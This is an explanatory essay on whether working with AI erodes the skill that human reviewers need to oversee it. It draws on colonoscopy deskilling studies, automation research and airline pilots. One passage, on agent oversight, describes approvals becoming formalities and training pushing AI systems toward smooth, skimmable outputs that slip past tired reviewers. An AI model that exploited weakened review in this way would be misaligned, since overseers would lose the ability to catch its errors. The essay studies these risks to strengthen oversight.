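# AI assistance, the loss of human skill and the removal of human reviewers

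## What is the claimed loop from AI assistance to removed reviewers?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to monitor an AI system's output and step in when it goes wrong. These reviewers can reject the output or correct it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and it is a common recommendation for AI in hospitals and businesses. Since the early 1980s, researchers who study automation have worried that working alongside a machine weakens the skill needed to check it. In a stronger version of this worry, managers cite the weakened checking as a reason to remove the reviewer, and the organisation then finds it hard to reverse the decision.

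A hypothetical radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, has ten years of experience and works at a hospital that has just bought an AI tool for chest X-rays. Her case is invented, though parts of it have real counterparts. She used to search every image herself. Now the software marks suspicious regions and drafts a report, which she corrects and signs. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, describes how such a reader drifts, after the hundredth scan or so, from evaluating the image to confirming the machine's output. After two years, she has hardly searched an image unprompted and is worse at spotting faint abnormalities, and she may well not know it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that an expert who gives up a task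 altogether knows she is out of practice, while one who keeps working with an AI sees good results every day and has little reason to suspect that her skill has declined.

Then the hospital asks her to vouch for the tool. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes a similar sequence for ChestLink, the company's chest X-ray software. The software first runs on the hospital's old images to estimate how much of the work it could take over. Next, it writes preliminary reports on new patients while hospital and company staff monitor them. Finally, it issues reports without a radiologist for images it rates as normal with high confidence. Oxipit says the software can automate up to 30% of daily X-ray work and presents this as relief for overworked doctors.

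Suppose the radiologist passes errors during the monitored phase that she would once have caught. The phase may end with few corrections on record, which makes the tool look better than it is, or an audit may find the errors and lead her managers to conclude that her review adds nothing. Either way, the managers have an argument for no longer having her read the scans that the tool marks as normal. A few years later, nobody at the hospital reads such scans daily and trainees no longer learn on them, so a manager who wants to restore human review has to find someone who can still teach it.

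### Five links, and what would refute each

The story joins five claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. AI assistance reduces practice: people who work with the AI do less of the underlying task themselves. This would be false if radiologists with the tool still searched each image and formed their own opinion about as often as before.
2. Less practice lowers unaided skill, which is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. Experienced workers who perform as well without the AI after a long period of using it as they did before it arrived would count against this.
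3. Lower unaided skill lowers review skill, which is how well a person spots errors in the AI's output. The refuting case is a group whose unaided performance has dropped and who still catch the AI's errors as reliably as ever.
4. Organisations use weak review to justify removing reviewers. This fails if removals turn out to rest on other grounds, or if organisations that discover weak review usually respond by retraining people.
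5. Removal is hard to reverse. Organisations that dropped their reviewers and restored competent ones quickly, at modest cost, would refute it.

Some doctors dispute that clinicians lose practice when they use AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues, 2026), a review for orthopaedic surgeons, argues that current medical AI exercises diagnostic reasoning because the clinician has to review, confirm or override each suggestion. It cites radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used an AI tool. But the residents had the tool's help while they scored, and Macnamara and colleagues warn against reading such results as learning. A group with a good assistant should outperform a group without one from the start, and may still do worse once the assistant is gone. Only a test with the AI off can show whether the clinicians' own skill has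 improved or declined, which is why so much attention has gone to doctors who perform colonoscopies and to their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one precancerous growth.

Losing unaided skill does not necessarily mean losing the skill to review an AI's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things that a human overseer may have to do. One is handover, where the person takes over because the AI has failed or reached its limits. The other is error detection, where the AI keeps running and the person has to notice that an output is wrong. The paper's example is a tool that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. If the tool crashes, the radiologist has to find the bleed herself, which takes unaided skill. If the tool assigns a low probability to a scan with a small bleed, she has to distrust a plausible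 answer, and for that it also helps to know what sort of bleed the tool tends to miss. A radiologist who reads scans well could therefore be a poor judge of the tool. Someone with weakened unaided skill could also still review well, most obviously in work where producing and checking are different activities. For example, a lawyer who has become slow at drafting contracts might still spot a missing clause.

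Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, holds that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. The World Economic Forum article goes further and makes the ability to do the job without the AI the test of real oversight. Both positions are plausible, and they are probably close to right for reading scans, where checking the tool means looking for the same bleed. But they assume that the ability to do a task and the ability to recognise the AI's errors decline together, which still has to be measured.

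The usual way to measure review skill is to plant seeded errors, known mistakes that the experimenter or employer has put into the work, and see which ones the reviewer finds. The share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches is the detection rate. On its own it can mislead, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Researchers therefore also use the sensitivity index, written d′, which takes false alarms into account:

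d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct outputs flagged)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A reviewer who flags 80% of the errors and 20% of the correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.7. One who flags 90% of the errors and 50% of the correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.3. The second reviewer catches more errors by flagging more outputs overall, but is worse at telling errors from correct outputs.

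Suppose the hospital's radiologists practice less and get worse at both reading scans unaided and reviewing the tool's output. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It does harm, but the hospital can repair it if it notices and has the radiologists read some scans without the tool again. A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction and resists reversal. Here the direction is toward less human review, and there is a ratchet only if weak review leads to the removal of reviewers and the removal lasts.

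Hospitals can also remove human reviewers for reasons other than lost skill. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, told a panel that AI could do the first reading of breast cancer screening images once regulation allows it, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. He cited savings and wider access to screening, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Another hospital executive said the AI at his system was "actually better than human beings". A San Diego radiologist told the same outlet that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. Nobody in that exchange argued that radiologists had lost their skill by working with AI. If most removals follow this pattern, the loop may play no part in them.

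An accounting firm is a small real example of how hard it can be to go back. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied how growing reliance on automation there made both the workers and the organisation complacent. Workers paid less attention to their tasks, to maintaining their competence and to assessing the output, and both they and their managers could fail to notice the resulting loss of skill. When the firm stopped using its automated service for fixed-asset accounts, the accountants could not complete the task without it, as iTnews' *AI and skillsets* reports. The firm still employed these accountants, and going back would presumably have been even harder if it had let them go, though the case cannot show that.

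### From control rooms to AI agents

The part of the argument about skill comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts by observing that system designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

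An operator's loss of practice causes problems when he has to take over. An experienced operator can change the setting of a process with few actions and move the output smoothly to its new level, whereas an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. The fine timing this takes fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". If the readings swing when he steps in, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. He also steps in only when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge depends on practice too, because people retrieve quickly what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which a classroom course does not replace.

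Bainbridge also saw that the damage could stay hidden for a generation. The operators who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An organisation can automate, see its staff handle occasional failures well, and wrongly conclude that the next cohort will too. She suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might need the most spending on operator training.

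Operators do not always give up the work willingly. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She expected people to remain in automated systems, partly because automating everything costs too much and partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without a human in them. Her paper makes the argument about practice, skill and monitoring, but it does not describe how poor monitoring would get the monitor dismissed.

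The current version of the worry is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files or running code, and ask a person for approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who works through an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and so loses some of the judgement needed to approve the agent's plans. The agent also produces more material than anyone can read, so experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they intervene less, they lose track of what the agent is doing, and their approval becomes a formality.

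Mitchell and colleagues add another loop, which runs through the AI's training. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human feedback, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can push the system toward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens the next review. This would be a serious problem even if no organisation ever removed a reviewer.

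They take up the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Their answer is that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in the middle of a plan she has to keep in her head, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. That is a good reason to expect the reviewing to be hard. It is a weaker reason to expect the reviewer herself to get worse. For that claim they rely on research into earlier automation, on users' own reports, and on early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Theirs is a position paper, and much of it goes to safeguards such as planted errors and regular work without the AI. (A rule that demands a minimum of recent hands-on work is a practice floor.)

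Oettl and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI performs a medical task entirely on its own, and that people will then develop higher-level skills, as they believe mathematicians did after the calculator. This timing is wrong for a reviewer. Macnamara and colleagues observe that if an AI became nearly perfect at a task, people might no longer need the skill. Losing the skill does the most harm before that point, while the AI still makes mistakes and a person is still responsible for them.

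### Four causes of poor review

A reviewer may miss the AI's errors without having lost any skill. Mitchell and colleagues list skill atrophy, reduced vigilance and overreliance in a single sentence, which may be enough for their purposes. Judging the loop requires separating these problems, because they begin at different times and need different remedies.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Wu describes a trainee looking at a scan on which the AI has labelled a small spot suspicious. She studies the spot harder than she otherwise would and interprets it to fit the label, which may be wrong. This can happen to a novice or an expert on the first day of use. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), which draws on work by Heudel and colleagues, the bias is especially strong in ambiguous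 or rare cases and under time pressure.

Vigilance decline is the fall in attention during long monitoring of a system that rarely errs. For example, a radiologist who has checked a long run of scans that the tool correctly marked as normal may be paying less attention when the one wrong result comes up. Bainbridge, citing wartime-era research on watchkeeping, wrote that even highly motivated people can sustain this kind of attention for only about half an hour, so this decline too can appear on the first day.

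Deskilling cannot happen immediately. A radiologist with ten years' experience reads images as well on the day the tool arrives as she did the day before. If she loses that skill, she loses it over months or years of not searching images herself.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. A resident who has always seen scans with the suspicious regions already marked may never learn to recognize disease as older colleagues did, from thousands of unmarked images. Never-skilling also cannot appear on the first day of AI use, because the AI has not yet displaced any training. But a hospital that hires the resident as a reviewer may face the problem on her first day in the job. Although they are optimistic, Oettl and colleagues consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

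Macnamara and colleagues suggest distinguishing a loss of skill from bias and complacency by taking the automation away. Bias and complacency then disappear, because there is no advice left to follow, but a loss of skill remains. An experiment in which people review an AI's work for the first time and miss many of its errors is therefore not evidence of deskilling. To show deskilling, a researcher has to test experienced people without the AI, before and after a long period of using it, or compare them with similar colleagues who never had it. A manager who audits reviewers rarely has that comparison. The audit counts missed errors, which doesn't show whether a reviewer has lost her skill or has spent too long at the screen.

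## Do doctors get worse at finding disease unaided after working with AI?

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where experienced doctors repeat one task thousands of times and clinics already count what they find. The doctor, an endoscopist, pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while searching the bowel wall on a monitor for small growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist usually removes those during the same examination.

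An endoscopist can miss a polyp because the camera never shows it, for instance when it sits behind a fold, or because she doesn't recognise it on the screen. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Polyp-detection software helps with polyps that appear on the screen. A neural network analyses the video in real time for shapes and structures typical of polyps and draws a green box on the monitor around anything suspicious. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a polyp, and she still has to steer the camera and look behind folds.

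Patients whose endoscopist has a high adenoma detection rate (ADR) are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it. International guidelines set a minimum ADR of 25%, and the American target is now 35%. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that the rate predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel.

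AI may weaken the link between a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and her patients' risk of bowel cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that, across 44 randomised trials, endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The link still holds for examinations done without AI, so a fall in a doctor's unaided ADR would be bad for her patients.

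### The drop in Poland

Four Polish centres began using polyp-detection AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

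Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, working unaided, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been before the AI (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

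The adenomas that doctors stopped finding seem to have been mostly the less dangerous ones. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (larger or more abnormal growths, closer to cancer) per examination before they started working with AI and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of close to half in the detection rate.

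It is less clear that the AI caused the drop. Between the two periods, the share of men among the patients rose from 38% to 45%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Budzyń and colleagues stress that men have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. But younger patients have fewer, and in the study's data being over 60 mattered more than being male. The researchers adjusted for both sex and age, but for age only by splitting patients into two groups at 60. For more than a third of the patients, they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

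The doctors' workload also rose. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Researchers could check this if they knew how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, but the Polish records did not include that time.

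The results with AI also fit a broader change. On AI days in the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before they had AI. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors had been as good as before and received the same boost, they should have reached about 34%. So whatever lowered their results also affected the examinations with AI. It could have been careless searching that spread to every examination, but it could equally have been a busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas to find.

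Much of the drop came from the centre with the highest starting rate, where detection fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Without that centre, the combined rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which is no longer statistically significant on a simple test. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at the better centres. A clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably look worse in the next three. Still, the rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the endoscopists improved.

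Even if the AI caused the drop, it is doubtful that the doctors lost skill through lack of practice. They still did 648 of these examinations without AI in the second period, and by the end of it they had done an average of about 39 each with AI, plus others that the study left out. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose real skill within three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues defend their result with much the same premise, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly drift in so short a time, so ordinary drift cannot explain the drop. But if those skills are so stable, a few dozen assisted examinations should not easily erode them either.

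The Polish researchers propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which fits better with a change of habit. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI's green box may keep searching less when the AI is off, though nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes. Where endoscopists look does seem to matter. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a separate study of 340 patients, in which the odds of finding an adenoma were about twice as high when the doctor directed more than 26% of her gaze at the edge of the picture.

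The journal printed several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who work with a reliable tool may shift effort from scanning each frame to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. The unchanged number of advanced adenomas is compatible with this. But the study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, and a doctor who exposes more of the bowel should find more adenomas.

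In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the damage is larger than the study shows. The study's ADR left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be stronger for these lesions. They also say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

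### No lasting change in Norway, no decline in Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study closer to what is needed. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 examinations between late 2021 and mid-2025. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The national registry uses this figure as a substitute for the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it does not require a laboratory report.

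The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed. They found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From the first phase to the last, the rate fell for three of the six doctors and rose for the other three.

The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected some of this gain to last. In the final phase, without the AI, the rate was 36.3%, but there was almost no improvement on the original rate after adjusting for who did the examinations (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase. The other four, who had found more polyps from the start, did nearly all the rest,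 and their combined rate was 37.5% before the AI and 38.8% after it.

The result for the experienced doctors is hard to interpret because the AI did not help them even when it was on. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If the doctors mostly ignored the tool, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. Zhou's own department at Stanford also saw no benefit when it tried the same product for three months (40.1% with AI and 41.8% without), and did not keep it. On average, the Norwegians' results did not drop when the AI went away, which is evidence against the other possible explanation, that they had relaxed their own search and the AI had made up the difference.

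The Japanese study ran for longer. A hospital in Yokohama installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and its doctors worked in both kinds of room from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference report on the same patients, gives an adenoma detection rate of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

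To see whether unaided detection changed over time, the researchers kept a running score that falls when a doctor finds an adenoma and rises when she does not, and compared it with limits for acceptable performance. They did this separately for doctors whose adenoma detection rate (ADR) was at least 25% before AI was introduced and for those with a lower rate. Over the three years, the doctors with the higher initial ADR got better at unaided examinations, while the others stayed about the same.

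*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, called this result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system. The result is evidence against a large, general decline. But everyone in the study used the AI, so the study can't show how the stronger doctors would have developed without it, and the improvement is poor evidence that the doctors learned anything from the AI. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) each did an average of about 44 of the matched unaided examinations over three years, enough to describe the groups but too few to follow individuals.

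Henry and East point out another problem in the Japanese figures, which is that doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of the same size. They suspect that the green boxes draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 20 mm across, a size at which AI should make little difference either way. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in a way that the matching missed.

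The letter makes the same point about adenomas with severely abnormal cells, but the evidence there is weaker. The reply reports 79 such adenomas without AI and 72 with it, a small difference. The percentages it quotes (4.6% and 3.0%) differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and AI adds many small ones to the total. The dispute is about examinations with the AI on, so it does not directly address deskilling, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a steady ADR as proof that doctors still find what matters most.

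### Why the studies disagree

| Study | When doctors worked without AI | What counted as a find | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | On AI-off days, while still using AI on other days | Any adenoma or cancer | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) | After the AI had gone | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | No significant change |
| Okumura and colleagues (Japan) | In rooms without AI, while still using AI in other rooms | Any adenoma | Maintained over three years |

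The Polish and Norwegian results disagree less than they seem to. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced Norwegians, so values between 0.76 and 0.89 are compatible with both. The low end of the Norwegian interval would mean that detection fell from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland, while the high end of the Polish interval would mean a drop of only about two points there. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant by the usual threshold. Pedersen and colleagues planned their study to detect a change of five percentage points, so it could easily have missed a real loss of two or three.

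The Polish and Norwegian studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so if working with AI mainly makes doctors worse at spotting very small adenomas, the decline would appear in the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland would then fit with the steady rate in Norway. However, the Norwegian measure relies on endoscopists estimating the size of each polyp by eye against an instrument, and doctors differ considerably in how they do this.

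Doctors' ordinary improvement over time may also have cancelled out a harmful effect of the AI. The less experienced Norwegians were, on average, 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and doctors at that stage would normally be improving. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to the three-year Japanese study. The objection is weaker for the experienced Norwegians, and it would not explain the fall in Poland.

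Pedersen and colleagues put most weight on timing. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their last-phase examinations came on average four months (for the experienced doctors) or six months (for the others) after those with AI. An effect that sets in during use and fades afterwards would appear in the Polish study but could be gone by the time the Norwegian doctors were tested. This distinction is often overlooked, even by the Polish researchers, whose reply to the letters describes worse performance "once AI was withdrawn", although the clinics had only switched it off for the day.

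Timing plausibly explains the results of two of the studies, but not the Japanese one. Those doctors also alternated between working with and without AI, for three years rather than three months, and their unaided detection held up. Steady learning could have offset a brief early dip, or the dip could have been too short to show up in three years of data. Alternatively, there may have been no such effect, and the Polish drop may have come from the disruption of early 2022. The amount of exposure also suggests this, because the experienced Norwegian doctors had each done about 180 AI-assisted examinations before they went back to working alone, several times as many as the average Polish doctor in the study.

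On present evidence, confounding is probably the better explanation for much of the Polish result, though AI use may have had some real effect on how carefully the doctors searched. None of the three studies combines unaided tests before, during and after AI use with a comparison group that never had the AI. The Polish study took no measurements after the AI was withdrawn, and the Norwegian study took no unaided measurements while it was in use. Neither study had such a comparison group.

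### What a temporary effect would mean for a ratchet

If the drop in unaided detection is real but temporary, a doctor can recover by working without the AI for a while. The drop would become permanent only if the hospital took her off the task before she had that chance.

Even a temporary drop in unaided skill could mislead a hospital, because hospitals normally judge their doctors and software while both are in use, which is when the drop would show. A manager looking at the Polish clinics in March 2022 would have seen detection rates of 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, and could have concluded that AI was improving detection. She would have had to look up the previous autumn's figures to notice that both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same thing has happened in some randomised trials, where doctors in the comparison group may have become used to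 AI, making the tool appear better than it is. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before.

Recovery also takes time working without the tool. The Norwegian doctors got that time because the study required it, whereas a hospital that has paid for the software has little reason to switch it off for months. Van de Sande and colleagues and Levartovsky and Kopylov both recommend a common alternative, which is to schedule regular periods without AI. But the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days. If AI caused their drop, those days did not prevent it, and a remedy would need longer breaks or something more than switching the software off. If the drop had other causes, the Polish study gives no reason to think that AI-free days are either ineffective or necessary.

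### Trainees and other specialties

One study reports that training with AI improved later unaided work. Orzeszko and colleagues followed six new endoscopists in Poland, three trained with polyp-detection AI and three without, through the first 1,000 examinations each did without AI after finishing training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. For serrated lesions, which are flat and hard to spot, the rates were 12.5% and 7.1%.

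This is the opposite of never-skilling. The researchers suggest that the frequent alerts during training may have taught the doctors to inspect the bowel in more detail. The AI-trained group did spend longer on it (9 minutes rather than 8), although the time was missing for 38% of patients. The training differed between doctors, not between patients, and there were only three doctors on each side, so the difference in ADR is less secure than the sample of 6,000 patients makes it look. Orzeszko and colleagues cite ADRs among trainees that range from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could produce a gap of five points. The researchers also did not assign the trainees to the two kinds of training at random.

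In radiology, studies with "deskilling" in the title do not always measure it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score 150 chest X-rays in three ways: without AI, with AI on demand, and with AI built into the process. The residents made fewer errors with the AI, and agreement between them rose by 22%. The study did not test how well they read X-rays unaided after months of using the tool.

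Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 for studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty. He found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on how doctors perform unaided after a period of using AI, and he classed it as an early signal. But his review does not mention the Norwegian or Japanese work, so it may also have missed studies in radiology or pathology.

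## How quickly do skilled workers lose abilities that automation has taken over?

Doctors have not worked with AI long enough to show what ten or twenty years of it would do to their skills, but older research on forgetting and on airline pilots can help. Since the early 1900s, psychologists have studied how people forget unused skills, mostly in experiments on people who stop a task altogether. Many airline pilots have spent most of their careers with autopilots and navigation computers. They are closer to people who review an AI's work, because they stay in the cockpit and supervise while a machine does much of the flying.

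### When people stop practising altogether

The best-known estimate comes from a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies) that Arthur and colleagues published in 1998. They gathered experiments from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test some time later. They measured the loss in standard deviations, which compares it with the ordinary spread of ability among people who have just finished training. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of that group. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, sets out their results by length of disuse:

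| Time without practice | Change in performance (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | +0.02 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | −1.27 | 3 |

Elsewhere Tatel gives the loss after more than a year as 1.40, but both figures come from only three results. The table shows a large loss within two weeks and a much smaller one by the third month. It makes no sense that people would recover the skill in between, so researchers presumably used different tasks for different intervals. Longer gaps do tend to go with larger losses, but nobody can use these figures to predict how quickly a particular skill will fade.

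Arthur and colleagues also compared kinds of task. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75), and more when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33). These differences matter for reviewers, whose work is mental and depends above all on accuracy. However, the cognitive tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, and nearly two-thirds of all the results came from artificial laboratory tasks. A radiologist's knowledge of what a tumour looks like is connected to far more related knowledge than a list of syllables is, which should make it harder to forget.

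Estimates for workplace skills are lower. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, reports an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and how long the skills went unused. None of its data go beyond 180 days, so it doesn't show what happens over years.

Tatel's own meta-analysis is much larger, with 457 sources, but covers only skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and speed by 0.06. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of this work, people lose half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months if measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months if measured by speed. The first figure is not a good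 estimate of how long someone who reviews an AI's work would keep their skills, because it describes people who had recently learned a physical skill and then hardly used it. Tatel points out that training rarely lasts long enough for a skill to become automatic, whereas a doctor with decades of practice has had much longer to reach that point.

Some of Tatel's other results are more encouraging for reviewers. When people had occasional chances to use the skill, their accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations a month less than without such chances, a difference equal to most of the average monthly loss. Speed showed no clear benefit. People also seemed to retain complex tasks somewhat better than simple ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people lose demanding judgement first.

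A lost skill is also quicker to learn the second time. Tatel describes how Swift, an early experimenter, practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself over 11 days. Hill tested how fast he could relearn typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was over 80. Across these early experiments, people performed worse after the break but relearned the skill in less time than they had first taken to learn it.

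*Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, most of which found that competence declines over time. How much people retained depended on the quality of their initial training, practice or refresher courses, personal factors and the complexity of the task. Novices who never practised after training declined faster than those who did. Thirty-nine of the studies were medical and one was about aviation, and the groups whose decline the review compared were novices or people with mixed or little experience. The review therefore offers little guidance on veterans, the people organisations usually have in mind when they promise expert oversight.

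### Pilots who supervise the automation

Unlike the people in most of these experiments, airline pilots never stop doing the job. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, begins with an accident in which the crew of an Airbus A321 switched off the autopilot to fly an approach to East Midlands airport by hand. They had not set the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, to guide them down, and they drifted slightly too high. They then switched off the flight director too and continued on basic instruments. The error was small and they had room to correct it, but the pilot could not steady the aircraft, which landed hard and struck its tail on the runway. Investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant contributing factor.

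To find out whether pilots fly poorly by hand because they lack practice, Ebbatson tested pilots of highly automated airliners on a demanding manual task that included an instrument approach and an aborted landing. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew poorly. *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) reports that those who had recently flown more by hand did better, particularly at holding the right airspeed. Their longer-term manual experience mattered less.

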